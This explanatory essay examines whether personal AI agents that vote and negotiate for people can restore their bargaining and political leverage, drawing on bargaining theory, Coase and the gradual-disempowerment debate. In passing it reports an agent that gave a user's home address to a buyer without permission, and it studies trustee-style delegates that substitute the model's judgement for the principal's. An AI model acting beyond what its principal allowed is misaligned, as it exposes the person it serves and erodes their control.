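# Can personal AI delegates restore citizens' leverage in politics and markets?

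## What a personal AI delegate is and what leverage consists of

A personal AI delegate is a software agent that learns what one person wants and then votes, deliberates or bargains for that person. That person is the delegate's principal, and the company that builds, hosts or sells the delegate is its provider. Landlords, employers and governments can run agents too, and theirs may well be better, but a personal delegate works for the tenant, worker or citizen.

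Since the 2000s, engineers and political theorists have hoped that software could let citizens take part in far more decisions than they have time for. A newer hope is that a personal AI agent might win back some of the influence people lose through gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in institutions that once needed them. The difficulty for both hopes is that influence over a landlord or a government rests largely on leverage, which is the ability to get better terms from another party because that party loses something if you refuse. A delegate can save someone an afternoon on the phone or explain a ballot measure well without increasing her leverage.

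### From e-democracy to agents on the phone

Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi (2005), in *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy*, wanted to use mobile agents that play roles to build software for civic tasks, such as attending conventions and voting for a candidate, mostly because these agents would make such applications easier for programmers to write and adapt. Hilbert (2007), in *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory*, described a more ambitious use of agents. In "deliberationware", the most futuristic of his eight scenarios for online democracy, software agents feed every opinion that citizens express into a system that sorts the arguments and searches for a common will, without representatives. He warned that the design of such a system would be decisive.

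César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed a personal software agent for each citizen. He presented the idea, "augmented democracy", in a 2018 TED talk and answered questions about it on a website, *Augmented Democracy*. Each citizen would have a "digital twin" that predicts how she would vote on a bill before parliament. It would learn from questionnaires, from her corrections when it guessed wrong and, if she agreed, from what she reads and buys. She would pick the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could change it at any time. Hidalgo wanted to use software because he thought participation was limited more by people's attention than by their means of communication. When Madrid let residents decide on some 30 million euros of public investment, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. But he asked only for unofficial, non-binding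 experiments, and he thought the software of the time was nowhere near good enough.

Language models changed that. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilian volunteers had made between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. They trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers and had the models predict the choices of the other half. The best model got about 77% right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This percentage measures fidelity, which is how often a delegate's choice matches the one its principal would have made. The models were not quite personal delegates, because they predicted strangers' choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic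 agents*, came closer to Hidalgo's picture. In their experiment with 746 people, an agent interviewed each participant and then argued for that person's priorities in a discussion with other agents.

Consumers can already use personal AI delegates in markets, while political delegates remain experimental. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created one in the first month and a half, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). OpenAI sells a rival, Dots, as part of a $100 subscription. A retired man in Houston told NPR that Muse had phoned companies for him, cancelled one subscription and negotiated another down, which saved him about $500 a year. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes a business coach in San Francisco who got $250 back by having an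 agent called Fo handle online returns she used to skip. These are stories from satisfied customers and the sums are small, but in the Houston case the software did conduct a negotiation.

### How much the delegate does alone

A delegate may give advice and leave every action to its principal, prepare an action and carry it out once the principal approves, or act alone within limits the principal set beforehand.

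Marta, an invented example, repairs bicycles for a living, rents a flat, and votes in a city that is asking residents to approve a sales tax for a new bus line. If her delegate is only an adviser, it reads the measure, works out that the tax would cost her around $90 a year, and points out that the line would pass her shop. If it acts with her approval, it fills in a draft ballot and gives its reasons, and she changes what she dislikes. If it acted alone, it would cast the vote and tell her afterwards, but public elections don't allow this because a human being has to vote.

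Her landlord wants to raise the rent from $1,400 to $1,550. If her delegate can only advise, it finds similar flats at $1,450 and suggests wording for a reply. With more freedom, it writes to the landlord itself, brings her an offer of $1,470 and waits for her approval. With full freedom, it accepts any rent below $1,480, and she learns about the new lease when her copy arrives.

In pay negotiations, the delegate can tell her what other shops offer and rehearse the conversation with her, or it can negotiate with the shop and bring her the result. It could also accept or refuse for her, but she might lose the job if it refuses. A misjudged refusal would affect her year much more than one misjudged vote among a hundred thousand, which changes almost nothing, so she has little reason to choose the same degree of delegation for every decision.

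*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the scale more finely, into five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Providers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a simple one run unsupervised all day, so the degree of delegation on offer is partly their choice.

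The middle of the scale can be unclear. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for sorting companies' agents by risk, describes the approver as someone the agent consults only when it needs approval in specified risk scenarios. The approver's control therefore depends on which scenarios are specified. Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions such as purchases, but one user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer without permission.

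### Obeying the principal or judging for her

Whatever it does alone, a delegate needs some rule for what counts as serving its principal. Political theory has two old answers. In the delegate role, a representative does what the people she represents say they want. In the trustee role, she does what she judges best for them. (The vocabulary is unlucky: a personal AI delegate can take either role.)

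The classic source is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774, just after the city elected him to the House of Commons. Henry Cruger, who had won Bristol's other seat, had told the same crowd that voters' instructions should bind their members. Burke rejected this. He said voters' wishes should weigh heavily with a member, but "Your Representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgement". He held that law-making was a matter of reason, and saw no sense in one group of men deliberating while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, decided without hearing the arguments. He also believed that members should serve the good of the whole nation rather than act as ambassadors from hostile interests. Burke acted on these views, and his voters grew so discontented that he could not hope to win in 1780. He withdrew and took a safe seat elsewhere.

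Not all of his reasons apply to software. Distance hardly matters when a delegate can summarise a debate for its principal in seconds and ask for instructions again. And a rent negotiation *is* a meeting of opposed interests, so Marta wants an ambassador there. But a representative may still know better than the person represented. Suppose she asks for the lowest possible rent, and the delegate finds that a slightly more expensive two-year lease would spare her the next increase. In the delegate role it takes the cheaper lease, perhaps after telling her about the other, while in the trustee role it takes the longer one.

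Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles, using a hundred invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off a yes or a no would leave that voter in the short and the long run, and voted for the option with the higher weighted total. Burke's trustee looked after the nation, whereas this one looks after a single voter. On cutting carbon emissions, where experts largely agree, support rose from 75% in the delegate role to nearly 100% when the trustee gave most weight to the long run. On admitting more immigrants, where experts do not agree, it rose from 59% to 92%, towards the position the models take by default when they have no voter to represent. Much of the trustee's judgement therefore seems to have come from the model. Bristol's voters could vote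 Burke out, but what Marta can do about a trustee whose judgement she distrusts depends a good deal on her provider.

### Leverage in a formula

Economists describe a two-sided negotiation by what there is to share and by what each side gets if the talks fail, its fallback. Call the total S, Marta's fallback d_p and the other side's fallback d_o. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides settle where the product of their gains over their fallbacks is largest; the lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) give the details. Nash treated the parties as equals. To let one side bargain better than the other, the textbook chapter *Bargaining Theory* gives each gain an exponent, and the exponents add up to one. With β for Marta's bargaining skill, a number between 0 and 1, and x for what she gets, the settlement maximises

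(x − d_p)^β × (S − x − d_o)^(1 − β).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives β/(x − d_p) = (1 − β)/(S − x − d_o), and solving for x gives

x = d_p + β(S − d_p − d_o).

Each side first receives its fallback. They then divide whatever remains, the surplus, and Marta's part of it is β.

Marta's repairs bring the shop $10,000 a month, so S = 100, measured in hundreds of dollars. If she leaves, she can get part-time work that pays $2,000, so d_p = 20. The shop could make do with a temporary mechanic and clear $4,000, so d_o = 40. If the two bargain equally well, β = 0.5. The surplus is 100 − 20 − 40 = 40, so Marta's wage is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, or $4,000 a month. The shop keeps the other $6,000.

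Suppose her delegate finds her a firm offer of $4,000 elsewhere. Her fallback is now 40, and her pay at the shop rises to 50. Her pay would also reach 50 if the delegate's bargaining raised β from 0.5 to 0.75, or if the shop's fallback fell to 20 because its temporary mechanic became less useful. The lecture site Game Theory 101 explains that a better alternative helps because the other side has to offer more to stop you from taking it. It adds that people often fail to use the alternatives they have. A delegate that reads job advertisements every night could correct that failure even if it has no skill at bargaining.

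Even with the greatest possible bargaining skill (β = 1), Marta gets only 60, because the shop will not accept less than the 40 it can earn without her. That limit, S − d_o, is what the shop would lose without her if it had been paying her nothing, and it is the part of the formula closest to leverage. If a machine let the shop earn 80 without her, there would be no surplus to divide, and she would get 20 however skilled her negotiator was. This is a small example of the fear about labour.

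β also covers more than cleverness. Game Theory 101 lists patience, reputation, credible commitments and knowledge of the other side's minimum among the sources of bargaining power. Patience has a formula of its own in *Bargaining Theory*, which goes back to Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model. Two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to party 1 by a factor δ₁ and to party 2 by δ₂. The party that makes the opening offer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the surplus. If both factors are 0.9, that is about 53%. If Marta opens but needs the money sooner, so that hers is 0.8, she gets about 36%. Software never tires of haggling. But her rent still falls due on the first of the month, and a tireless delegate does nothing about that.

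Finally, transaction costs, which are the time, money and effort of finding a counterpart, agreeing terms and enforcing them, come out of S. If they take 10 of the 100 in the wage example, Marta ends up with 35. Sometimes they take all of S, as with the returns that the San Francisco coach used to let go. Delegates can make their easiest gains by reducing these costs, and those gains need not come at anyone else's expense.

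### Where citizens' leverage comes from

The formula fits voting badly because nobody bargains with a single voter. Yet most political leverage starts with votes, since a politician who loses enough of them loses office. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues write in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that people in liberal democracies exercise power mainly by electing representatives, and in some countries also through referenda. Marta's delegate may help her vote more wisely, but it doesn't give her a second vote. She may gain more leverage by pooling her vote with others. One way to do this is liquid democracy, in which each person may vote directly or pass the vote to someone else, who may pass it on again.

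Purchases and labour fit the formula better, because a seller loses revenue and an employer loses output when somebody refuses. The company that lowered the Houston man's subscription price presumably did so because he could cancel.

Legal rights hold even when the other side doesn't need her. A minimum wage or a tenant's right to stay limits how bad Marta's fallback can be, provided that she knows about it and can afford to enforce it. A delegate could help with both. But legislatures grant such rights and can repeal them, so in the long run these rights depend on votes.

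Organising worsens the other side's fallback. Marta's landlord can find a new tenant for one flat within a month, but if all forty households in the building refuse the increase together, his fallback is an empty building. Tenants' unions have long worked this way, but it takes many evenings of meetings. A coalition, meaning a group of principals whose delegates negotiate as one party, might need fewer meetings.

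## The case that delegates give citizens power in markets and politics

The evenings tenants spend organising and the afternoon a customer spends on hold with a subscription company are both transaction costs. The most developed version of the hopeful case, which goes back to Ronald Coase's argument about straying cattle, is that transaction costs are a large part of why ordinary people get poor terms, and that delegates can remove most of them.

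### Bargaining instead of regulation

When a business harmed its neighbours, such as a factory whose smoke drifted over nearby houses, most economists wanted the government to tax it, make it pay damages or keep it out of the area. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) replied that the harm runs in both directions, since protecting the neighbours harms the factory. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides could find the best solution themselves.

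His main example is a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops, which sell for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three steers destroy 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the third steer, so keeping it means turning down that money. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he ends up with the same herd, and the law determines only who pays whom.

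Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a simple rule would miss. Suppose a field yields crops worth $12 and costs $10 to farm, so the farmer makes $2. The rancher's cattle destroy $3 worth of the crops, which he has to pay for. Both would be better off if the rancher paid the farmer $2.50 to leave the field empty. Coase noted that the exact payment depends on how shrewdly each side bargains, which β represents in Marta's wage formula.

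He also called the assumption of free bargaining "very unrealistic". When transaction costs exceed what a deal is worth, the parties make no deal, and their initial legal rights decide the outcome. He considered direct regulation a possible answer to smoke that reaches a great many people. His argument therefore supports bargaining only where transaction costs are low, and the hopeful writers think AI agents are about to lower them enough almost everywhere.

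### A delivery truck on Marta's street

Seb Krier makes that claim most fully in his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He expects each person to have an AI advocate, built on artificial general intelligence and more capable than today's agents. In his view, governments resorted to blunt rules because millions of people had no cheap way to find one another and agree on terms. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing. A delegate could also use details that no planner has, such as whether the person it represents tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.

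Krier's best example is a delivery truck that could take a shortcut down a street where a child with asthma lives. He gives no prices, so the ones that follow are invented.

Each of the twelve households on Marta's street has a delegate that works out how much its principal would want for putting up with one diesel truck. Eleven households want 10 cents each, and the child's parents want $1.50. The delegates publish the total, $2.60, as the price of entry. The truck's agent reads this price while planning the route. Driving round would cost only $2 in fuel and time, so the truck stays away. A detour would cost a later truck, full of frozen food, $5, so its agent pays the $2.60 and the truck drives through. Every household gets what it asked for. When a neighbour goes into labour, the delegates cut the price for her car to zero or below. Automated escrow handles the payments, holding the money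 until both sides have done their part, and a court can enforce payment if the trucking company refuses to pay.

A ban on diesel trucks would have kept out the frozen food too, and with no rule, both trucks would have driven past the child's window. Krier once lived in a London neighbourhood that closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. With agents, he writes, taxis could have paid to drive through.

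Some of his other examples are less appealing. He dislikes sugar taxes because people whose diet costs the health system nothing pay them too. He would instead have a health insurer's agent look at what you eat and offer a lower premium if you let your own agent discourage you from buying sweets. A commenter on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, pointed out that this puts your eating habits in the insurer's hands. Once most customers accept the discount, the full premium becomes a penalty for those who refuse.

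Krier also thinks delegates would shift power towards people who have little of it. A billionaire who wanted a public beach to himself for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone he shut out. The delegates of 10,000 people living near a factory could agree almost instantly on one price for extra pollution, and homeowners facing a developer could pool their delegates in a "bargaining club". These people's leverage comes from their existing right to refuse, which their delegates make worth using.

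### Why people would use agents, and who would supply them

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, start from the same fall in transaction costs but are more guarded about where it leads. They observe that people don't enjoy watching software compile a price list. People will use an agent because it decides better than they would, or because it decides about as well, perhaps slightly worse, for far less effort. People will also have agents do things they would otherwise not have bothered to do.

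The chapter predicts that people will first adopt agents where they already pay a human to act for them, as in real estate. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who do it every day, and an agent that draws on millions of past sales could make up for that inexperience. Selling a home is easier to delegate than buying one, though, because a seller mostly wants a high price soon. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and may not be able to say how much each matters, so an agent has more ways to get a buyer's preferences wrong.

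Who supplies the agent matters as much as what it can do. The chapter distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a customer borrows from the platform she is visiting, like shoes at a bowling alley. Only the bring-your-own agent is a personal delegate. It carries her instructions from shop to shop and can compare their offers, but a shop may slow it down or block it. The shop's own agent runs smoothly and has better data, but it may steer her towards whatever the shop wants to sell.

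In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published reply to the chapter, Rothschild expects consumers to end up with agents they control that deal directly with businesses' agents. But he warns that the big platforms could keep their customers locked in by limiting which outside agents may communicate with the platforms' own.

Agents could turn out to be cheap or expensive. Top human negotiators are expensive because they are scarce, whereas copying software costs almost nothing. But if agents perform better with more computing power, their price may rise with the stakes. Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computing to level off eventually, and agents might then be free and funded by advertising, as search engines are. Marta would pay nothing, but the paying customers would be advertisers.

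They also expect new frictions:

- **Congestion.** Studies they cite found that software help with applications gets job seekers hired more often. When everyone has such help, employers drown in applications and find it harder to pick the right person.
- **Obscure prices.** A shop whose customers' agents can compare every offer has a reason to make its offers hard to compare. Many economists expected the internet to make prices converge, and it largely didn't.
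- **Personal prices.** An agent that reveals its principal's tastes gets her a better match, but it may also reveal how much she would pay. In terms of the bargaining formula, S grows and her share of it may shrink.
- **Fake people.** One person can run a thousand agents that pose as a thousand customers, so markets will need ways to prove that a real and distinct human stands behind each one.

Some remedies deliberately bring back transaction costs. Social media platforms might charge for each post, and Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets site owners charge agents for each visit. One of Krier's readers argued that the effort of doing something can be useful because it shows that you mean it. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on people's welfare an empirical question, and nobody can yet answer it.

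### Delegates that watch, advise and vote

In politics, representatives can neglect voters partly because so few voters have time to watch them. The political economist Andrew Hall, who runs the Stanford research lab Free Systems, told Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that a small and rather extreme minority captures many local bodies because everyone else is busy. He wants to give each citizen a "tireless, automated delegate" that does the watching. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* sets out his plan. By political superintelligence he means tools that help citizens and officials understand politics and act on what they understand. He doesn't expect them to resolve conflicts of values. The delegate would follow council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect the citizen, comment on proposed regulations, claim benefits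 she hasn't got round to claiming, and suggest how to vote.

Hall cites a study of American newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg. Where the press covered politicians more heavily, voters knew more about them and legislators worked harder. This is good evidence for having delegates watch politicians. Marta's councillor already wants to keep her vote, and a delegate that tracks what he does makes the threat of losing it more real. The study is weaker evidence for letting delegates act, since newspaper readers still did their own voting. Hall also lists problems he has not solved, including that agents can drift from their instructions and that the companies behind the models control them.

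Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more interested in direct democracy. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, begins with the problems of ballot measures. Citizens can only vote yes or no on a fixed text, so a popular idea may fail because it is badly worded and then wait years for another chance. More measures would mean more reading, and entries in voting guides already run to several dense pages per measure. A proxy that knows its principal's views could handle ballots with hundreds of items, and questions with more than two answers. Eventually, millions of proxies could form a giant legislature, debating and voting while their principals step in on the issues they care about most. Schneier and Sanders hope this would give more say to people who seldom vote and to minorities who never win a district, but they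 also worry that citizens would forget how to practice democracy themselves.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a legislature in which every citizen has an AI agent and the agents vote on every bill. She compares each agent to a lawyer who works for you and knows more than you do. Because the public can swing to extremes, especially when it bears no responsibility for the results, she would keep basic principles in a constitution that is harder to change than ordinary law.

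Her answer on the secret ballot is less convincing. She says that armies and banks protect their digital systems, and that people who share their politics on social media no longer value political privacy much. But the secret ballot exists partly to protect people whom others can punish. Marta might have a reason to tell her agent to vote differently on rent control if her landlord could find out how it voted.

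Divya Siddarth runs the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which asks people in seventy countries what they want from AI. In her talk *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025) says that such consultations are good for learning about people's values but poor at constraining power, because the people consulted rarely have any leverage. CIP's own consultations took place because someone thought they would be helpful, and nobody had to act on them. She says that people have agency as citizens and as participants in fair markets, and that AI could erode both kinds. She therefore wants to treat personal agents as democratic infrastructure, meaning representatives that help people "choose, negotiate and exit". Exit matters most because an agent that can move its principal to another provider, insurer or employer, unlike a survey, gives her a better alternative if a negotiation fails.

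Her organisation, CIP, gives a more modest example. *There will soon be millions of AI agents working on our behalf* describes a hypothetical state that plans to phase out petrol cars. Each citizen's agent forecasts how the law would affect that person's finances and local air quality, and legislators see the conditions under which people would accept it. Legislators would learn far more than any poll could tell them, but they could still ignore it, which is the weakness Siddarth finds in public consultation.

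Public bodies have begun to take an interest in delegates. ARIA, a British government research funder, published a programme thesis in which Obadia (2026) describes a coming era of agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate cheaply for people. Some of the people making the case for delegates work for or advise companies that stand to gain if people delegate more, though this doesn't make them wrong. Krier works for Google, and one of the five economists behind *The Coasean Singularity* works for Amazon. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes Muse.

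### How much the agent may decide alone

Hall would give delegates the least autonomy. His delegate mostly watches and advises, and the policymaking agents he mentions would work alongside human supervisors. He wants to try anything bolder where mistakes do little harm, for instance in shareholder votes. CIP wants an agent that can act alone but checks with the person it represents when a decision is ambiguous or the stakes are high.

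Schneier and Sanders think a proxy needs to consult Marta on a new measure only when her past votes leave it unsure of her position. When it guesses wrong, she corrects it and learns how far to trust it. Schneier and Sanders call having proxies cast votes far more speculative than having them give advice. In Lavi's version, the agent instead votes on everything unless its owner steps in, and the owner decides how much freedom it has.

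Krier goes furthest in markets, where his agents would handle a million tiny transactions in the background. In politics, he imagines a continuous liquid democracy in which agents pass votes to trusted experts on each subject, although he would exclude nuclear safety rules and monetary policy.

These differences have more to do with the number of decisions involved than with temperament. People won't approve a 10-cent payment for every passing truck, so Krier's street works only if the delegates act alone. The same is true of Lavi's parliament, which has hundreds of bills. Hall's watchdog would be useful even if it only sent messages. Mistakes about what a principal wants are therefore a minor problem for Hall's plan, but could make Krier's and Lavi's unworkable.

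### Who starts with the rights

On Marta's street, the truck had to pay because the residents had a right to clean air. If trucks instead have a right to drive wherever they like, the residents must offer $2 to make the first truck go round. Eleven households offer 10 cents each. The child's parents would still want $1.50 to accept the fumes, but they are poor and can spare only 50 cents. The offers total $1.60, so the truck drives through. The people, the truck and the freedom to bargain are the same as before, but the child now breathes the fumes because the trucks hold the legal right.

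Coase's rancher kept the same herd under either law, but that result depends on conditions that the popular version of the theorem leaves out. As Medema (2020) states the theorem, if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will use resources efficiently whoever has the rights at the start. But they will arrive at the *same* efficient use only under further conditions, one of which is that people's wealth doesn't limit the values they can express. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts a proof by Leonid Hurwicz that points the same way. When wealth affects what people will pay, different starting rights can lead to different outcomes, all of them efficient. In economics, "efficient" means only that nobody can gain any more without someone else losing, so an efficient outcome can still be bad for the child's parents.

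Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute simply because he needs cash now. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to get it, which favours whoever holds it first. Krier calls the starting rights a constitutional choice. He would begin with those that centuries of law have laid down and leave changes to democratic politics. He would have agents vote with equal weight, regardless of their principals' wealth, on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, and would reserve bidding for things like delivery routes.

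Part of this reply relies on courts, property law and legislatures, which already exist. But no institution yet runs his equal-weight votes between agents, and somebody would have to decide which disputes go to the vote and which to the highest bidder. For example, a dispute over a truck passing near an asthmatic child could be treated as a question about a delivery route or as a community matter. His remedy against residents who name absurd prices to block a building is to charge them a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, which also requires an authority that can collect it. Krier admits that the democratic systems he relies on are slow and often captured, and he counts on agents to improve them, so his market proposal can be fair only to the extent that his political one succeeds.

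### Bargains that nobody can enforce

Bargaining fails, even at no cost, when the parties gain by breaking the deal. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is good for them as a group, because part of the damage each one causes falls on the others. Even if they can negotiate at no cost, each firm does better by automating while the others hold back, so an agreement among all of them doesn't last. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Agents would lower the cost of negotiating without changing what each firm gains by breaking an agreement.

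A state can usually enforce agreements between others, but no higher authority can enforce the state's own. Suppose a government offers coal miners ten years of payments if they stop resisting the closure of their mine. Once the mine is shut, the miners have nothing left to withhold and the government has little reason to keep paying. The miners foresee this and refuse, although the deal would have left both sides better off. The "political Coase theorem" holds that people who can bargain freely will agree on efficient policies however power is distributed among them. The economist Daron Acemoglu objects that the powerful cannot credibly promise not to use their power later. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment on this problem, in which players who had more ways to commit themselves reached better outcomes, even when the opportunities to commit were unequal.

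Krier offers two replies. First, agents would put prices on public record, and it is harder to steal something when everyone can see what it is worth. Second, governments should automate the checks on themselves, with software that audits spending, looks for signs of corruption and detects when an industry has captured its regulator. Both would help where voters or judges can punish a government that breaks its word. But publicity alone does not force a government to keep its word. The automated auditors do not exist on anything like the scale he needs, and the governments they are supposed to restrain would have to install them.

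Lavi faces the same problem. Her system needs leaders who would set it up and then step aside, but people who work hard to get power usually want to keep it. She admits that this makes the model almost paradoxical, and answers with a version of Pascal's wager, in which the model has a slight chance of coming about if somebody develops it and no chance otherwise. That is a fair reason to research the system but a weaker reason to build it, because the wager leaves out the bad outcomes. For example, a country might set up agents that vote for its citizens and then find that its rulers had kept control of the agents.

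### Worse agents for poorer people

If delegates bargain for everyone, those with better delegates may win. Krier expects the gap to close by itself as agents become a commodity, and says a billionaire's phone today is no better than yours. In the meantime, he would have governments or charities pay for basic agents, much as they pay for public defenders. One option is an agent voucher, similar to the credits Swedish families can spend at a school of their choice. He would make the vouchers generous for voting, healthcare and education, but would not spend public money on disputes over parking or lawn ornaments.

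He acknowledges that whoever draws up the list of essential services looks a lot like the central planner he wants to get rid of. So he also suggests a basic allowance of computing power, which each person could spend as they liked, and thinks a mixture of the two might work best. Neither exists yet. The nearest thing in politics is a proposal to give every citizen a personal agent, which an MIT professor made at India's AI summit in February, according to *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure* (Sajjanhar, 2026).

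Vouchers would guarantee everybody an agent. That may be enough for voting, where Marta needs an agent that understands her but doesn't have to outbid anyone. The phone comparison is shakier for bargaining, because a better negotiator, unlike a better phone, might let the billionaire take money from you. If Shahidi and colleagues are right that computing power could improve an agent's performance, at least up to a point, people will buy more of it when more is at stake. Marta would have to pay for extra computing out of her own allowance to argue about one rent, while her landlord could use whatever he buys on all forty of his flats.

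## Two arguments that delegates are not enough

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), thinks inequality between agents, such as Marta's and her landlord's, will weaken ordinary people even if they all have loyal delegates. Stronger delegates would ease this worry, but not that of deliberative democrats, who hold that citizens should reason together before they decide. They think a delegate could vote exactly as Marta would and still leave her city worse off, because she would not have listened to anyone, changed her mind or explained herself.

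### Companies and states get agents too

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) assumes, for the sake of argument, that each person has an AI aligned with them. But companies and states have aims too. As an illustration, Kulveit supposes that people have 60% of the world's agency (roughly, the power to get things done) and that companies and states have 20% each. If only people got agents, the shares held by companies and states would shrink. Kulveit finds it strange to expect that individuals will get AIs that follow their intentions while the AI labs and the US government get none. Krier would presumably agree, since the delivery truck and the health insurer in his examples have agents.

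How the shares change depends on how much each side gains. If agents doubled everyone's agency, the shares would stay at 60, 20 and 20. If they doubled people's agency but multiplied that of companies and states by five, people's share would fall to 37.5% (120 units out of 320), although each person could do twice as much as before. Kulveit gives no such multipliers, but he has several reasons to expect companies and states to gain more than people.

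One argument is that money buys stronger agents. A government might guarantee every citizen some minimum of AI, but whoever pays for more computing gets a better agent. Companies can already afford better lawyers than you can, and Kulveit thinks AI will probably widen the imbalance. Companies now rely on human brains, just as you do. On some questions a company can do no better than the cleverest person on its staff, so a determined customer sometimes outwits it. Once both sides rely on AI instead, that limit disappears, and he expects your cheap model to lose to the company's expensive one.

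This step is plausible but not certain. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) says that unequal agents could deepen existing divides, but that agents could also be a powerful equaliser under the right conditions. Much depends on whether extra computing keeps improving results. If the gains level off, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, a cheap agent may be good enough for most of what Marta needs.

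Kulveit's most unusual premise is that companies have more to gain than people do from moving their thinking onto computers. Kulveit would also bet that Google is easier to upload than a person. A brain is good at running one person but bad at running a company, so a company has to divide its thinking among many employees, and it loses information and time whenever they coordinate or wait for a decision. Software could remove much of that loss, but Marta has none to remove because all her thinking already happens in one head.

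He says little about why, but one reason might be that a company's aims are already written down in budgets, contracts and sales targets, which software can read, while Marta's delegate has to learn her aims by asking her and by guessing wrong. But a company's written targets often conflict, and its managers have aims of their own, so a company that automates its decisions may build these conflicts into the software.

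Finally, suppose the law limited companies to the same model everyone else uses, so that their only advantage was running more copies of it. Kulveit thinks people would still lose ground, because a company can design its agents to share information and plan together, while the delegates of a million people serve a million different sets of aims. In Marta's building, one tenant may want the lowest possible rent and another may want the lift repaired. A third is moving out in spring and would take cash to drop the matter. The landlord's agents all work toward the same goal, and they can offer the third tenant that cash.

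Krier's answer is to pool delegates in a "digital union". In his bargaining club, each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum she would accept from a developer, and software turns these sums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. This works well for people who differ only in their price. Marta's neighbours differ in what they want, so their delegates would have to bargain with one another before they could bargain with the landlord. Kulveit thinks it is important to advance AI's ability to help people coordinate ahead of its other abilities.

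### A smaller share of a larger sum

Kulveit is mostly concerned with *relative* agency, which someone can lose while getting better terms. In the wage example, transaction costs of $1,000 left Marta with $3,500 a month. Suppose agents on both sides eliminate those costs, but the shop's agent negotiates better, so that β, Marta's bargaining skill, falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Her monthly wage is now $2,000 + 0.4 × $4,000 = $3,600. She gets a smaller share of the surplus but $100 more a month. The agents leave her worse off only if β falls below 0.375.

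If the shop has an agent and she has none, β might be 0.2, and she would get $2,800. This fits Kulveit's concession that delegates help "on the margin". He would rather everyone had a delegate than only companies and states.

Under the formula, a stronger agent also can't push Marta below her fallback of $2,000, provided she knows what her fallback is and doesn't fall for a bluff. And Kulveit's comparison sets one person against one company, but the agent for the repair shop across town may also try to hire her. As long as companies compete, she can gain from their agents' cleverness even when she has no clever agent of her own.

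Politics is harder, because influence over a law is largely relative. The city either builds the bus line or it doesn't. If a car dealers' association lobbies five times as well as before, Marta may have less say than she had, even though she can now write a good letter to her councillor.

Kulveit acknowledges that it is "not clear" that the weaker agent loses, and he wants a theory of how differences in thinking power affect the agreements parties can reach. ACS tried to study this by having AIs bargain with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. Other researchers have since taken up the question.

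### A state that wants its citizens to have power

Kulveit's best guess is that people need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens", by which he means institutions whose purpose is to preserve individuals' power to act. This fits the formula, because legal rights support Marta's fallback however good the other side's agent is, and no delegate can create those rights by negotiating well.

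States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed their work and taxes, and AI may end that need. Kulveit's remedy therefore depends on an institution that his own thesis puts in danger. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how economic power shapes politics and culture, and how cultural changes feed back into politics and the economy, until people's loss of influence becomes effectively irreversible. As Kulveit points out, the paper also recommends developing AI delegates that faithfully advocate for people's interests. He objects only to treating them as the whole solution.

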